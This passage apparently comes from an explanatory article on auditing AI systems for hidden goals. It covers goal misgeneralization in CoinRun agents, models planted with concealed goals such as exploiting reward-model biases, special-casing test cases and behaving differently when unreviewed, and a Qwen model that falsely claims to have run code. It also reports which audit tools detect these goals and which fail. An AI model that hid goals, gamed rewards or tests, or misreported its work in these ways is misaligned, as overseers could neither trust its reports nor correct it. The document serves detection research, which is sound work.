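| Red cross | 5 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Black cross | 4 | 0 | 4 |
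| Red ring | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Black ring | 0 | 4 | 3.2 |

After training on the red cross, the agent values a black cross four times as much as a red ring, because shape is more salient than colour. The last column also shows the same lasting influence of earlier goals that Brown and Young saw in real agents. In this example, the agent would choose the red cross over its latest goal about 69 percent of the time.

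The model used 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents, and predicted their preferences better than the simpler versions tested. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. All the agents used the same kind of network in the same kind of maze.

The researchers listed the features in advance, so the model could not represent an agent that had learned to head for a corner. Unusually poor predictions might be a sign that a feature was missing, but they would not show which one.

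### Searching a language model for a planted goal

In a blind audit, researchers plant a hidden goal in a model and ask people who do not know the goal to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four human teams a model whose goal was to exploit the biases of reward models while hiding that it did so. Three of the teams found the goal.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such a model. The researchers first trained Llama 3.3 70B on made-up documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to act on most of these biases but held out five. The model acted on those five as well, which suggests it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the goal.

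After that, the model's answers almost never acknowledged the secret, even when the questioner already knew it. Marks and colleagues had made their model continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, which revealed relevant information in 11.4 percent of samples. The same technique almost always failed on the replication. Looking inside the network was more promising, because one feature became active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether it was adding decimals or recommending a film. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical topics, and no team tested whether it would have led them to the goal.

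Human teams cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. The investigator could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The table shows its success rates with some of the tools.

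| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Many generated openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The most useful tools needed no access to the model's inner workings. For example, when the investigator had one model write users' messages, many of the imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then checked how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism.

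The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2 percent on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more effectively not to confess. On these models, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary chat.

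The investigator sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. A tool that reads internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator usually kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

### Do planted goals resemble accidental ones?

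Planted goals are probably easier to find in some ways than unplanned ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge in *AuditBench* that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of it, which may be easier to detect than a tendency that developed throughout training. The training data also reveal the planted goal, and some of the best tools worked by getting the model to reproduce text like its training documents or conversations. The original CoinRun levels contain no comparable clue to the agent's goal.

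An accidental goal may be easier to find in another respect, because nobody has trained the system to hide it. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin as soon as researchers moved it, so the difficulty was in thinking of the right test.

In audits with planted goals, guesses can also be checked against a known answer. The investigator in *AuditBench* could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed, whereas a developer with ten plausible guesses would have to find out which one was right. If the investigator had found an accidental flaw in the original Llama model instead of the planted goal, the benchmark would have counted this as a failure.

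A method from November 2026 worked on both planted and accidental behaviours. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small share of its parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should pick it up more easily. They measure this with the ratio

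$$\frac{\text{strength of the behaviour after training a share } p \text{ of the parameters}}{\text{strength after training all of them}}.$$

The experiment used five models with planted behaviours that appeared only when the prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. Ordinary tests, including attempts to trick the models, could not distinguish these models from harmless ones. With 5 percent of the parameters, the new method identified the right behaviour in four of the five.

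For an accidental case, Kane and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code it has not run. Their usual test prompts showed no sign of this behaviour. But after they trained 5 percent of the parameters in an added adapter, the ratio was 0.64 for it and 0.00 for two behaviours the model was not known to have. Researchers had already found the false claims through a large search for unusual prompts, so Kane and colleagues confirmed a known problem rather than discovering a new one. They have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

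With this method, an auditor doesn't have to know which situation triggers a behaviour, but still has to name the behaviour and write examples of it. If a language-model agent had a problem like CoinRun's, the auditor would need to suspect that the agent was pursuing something other than its intended goal, and have a good idea of what that was.
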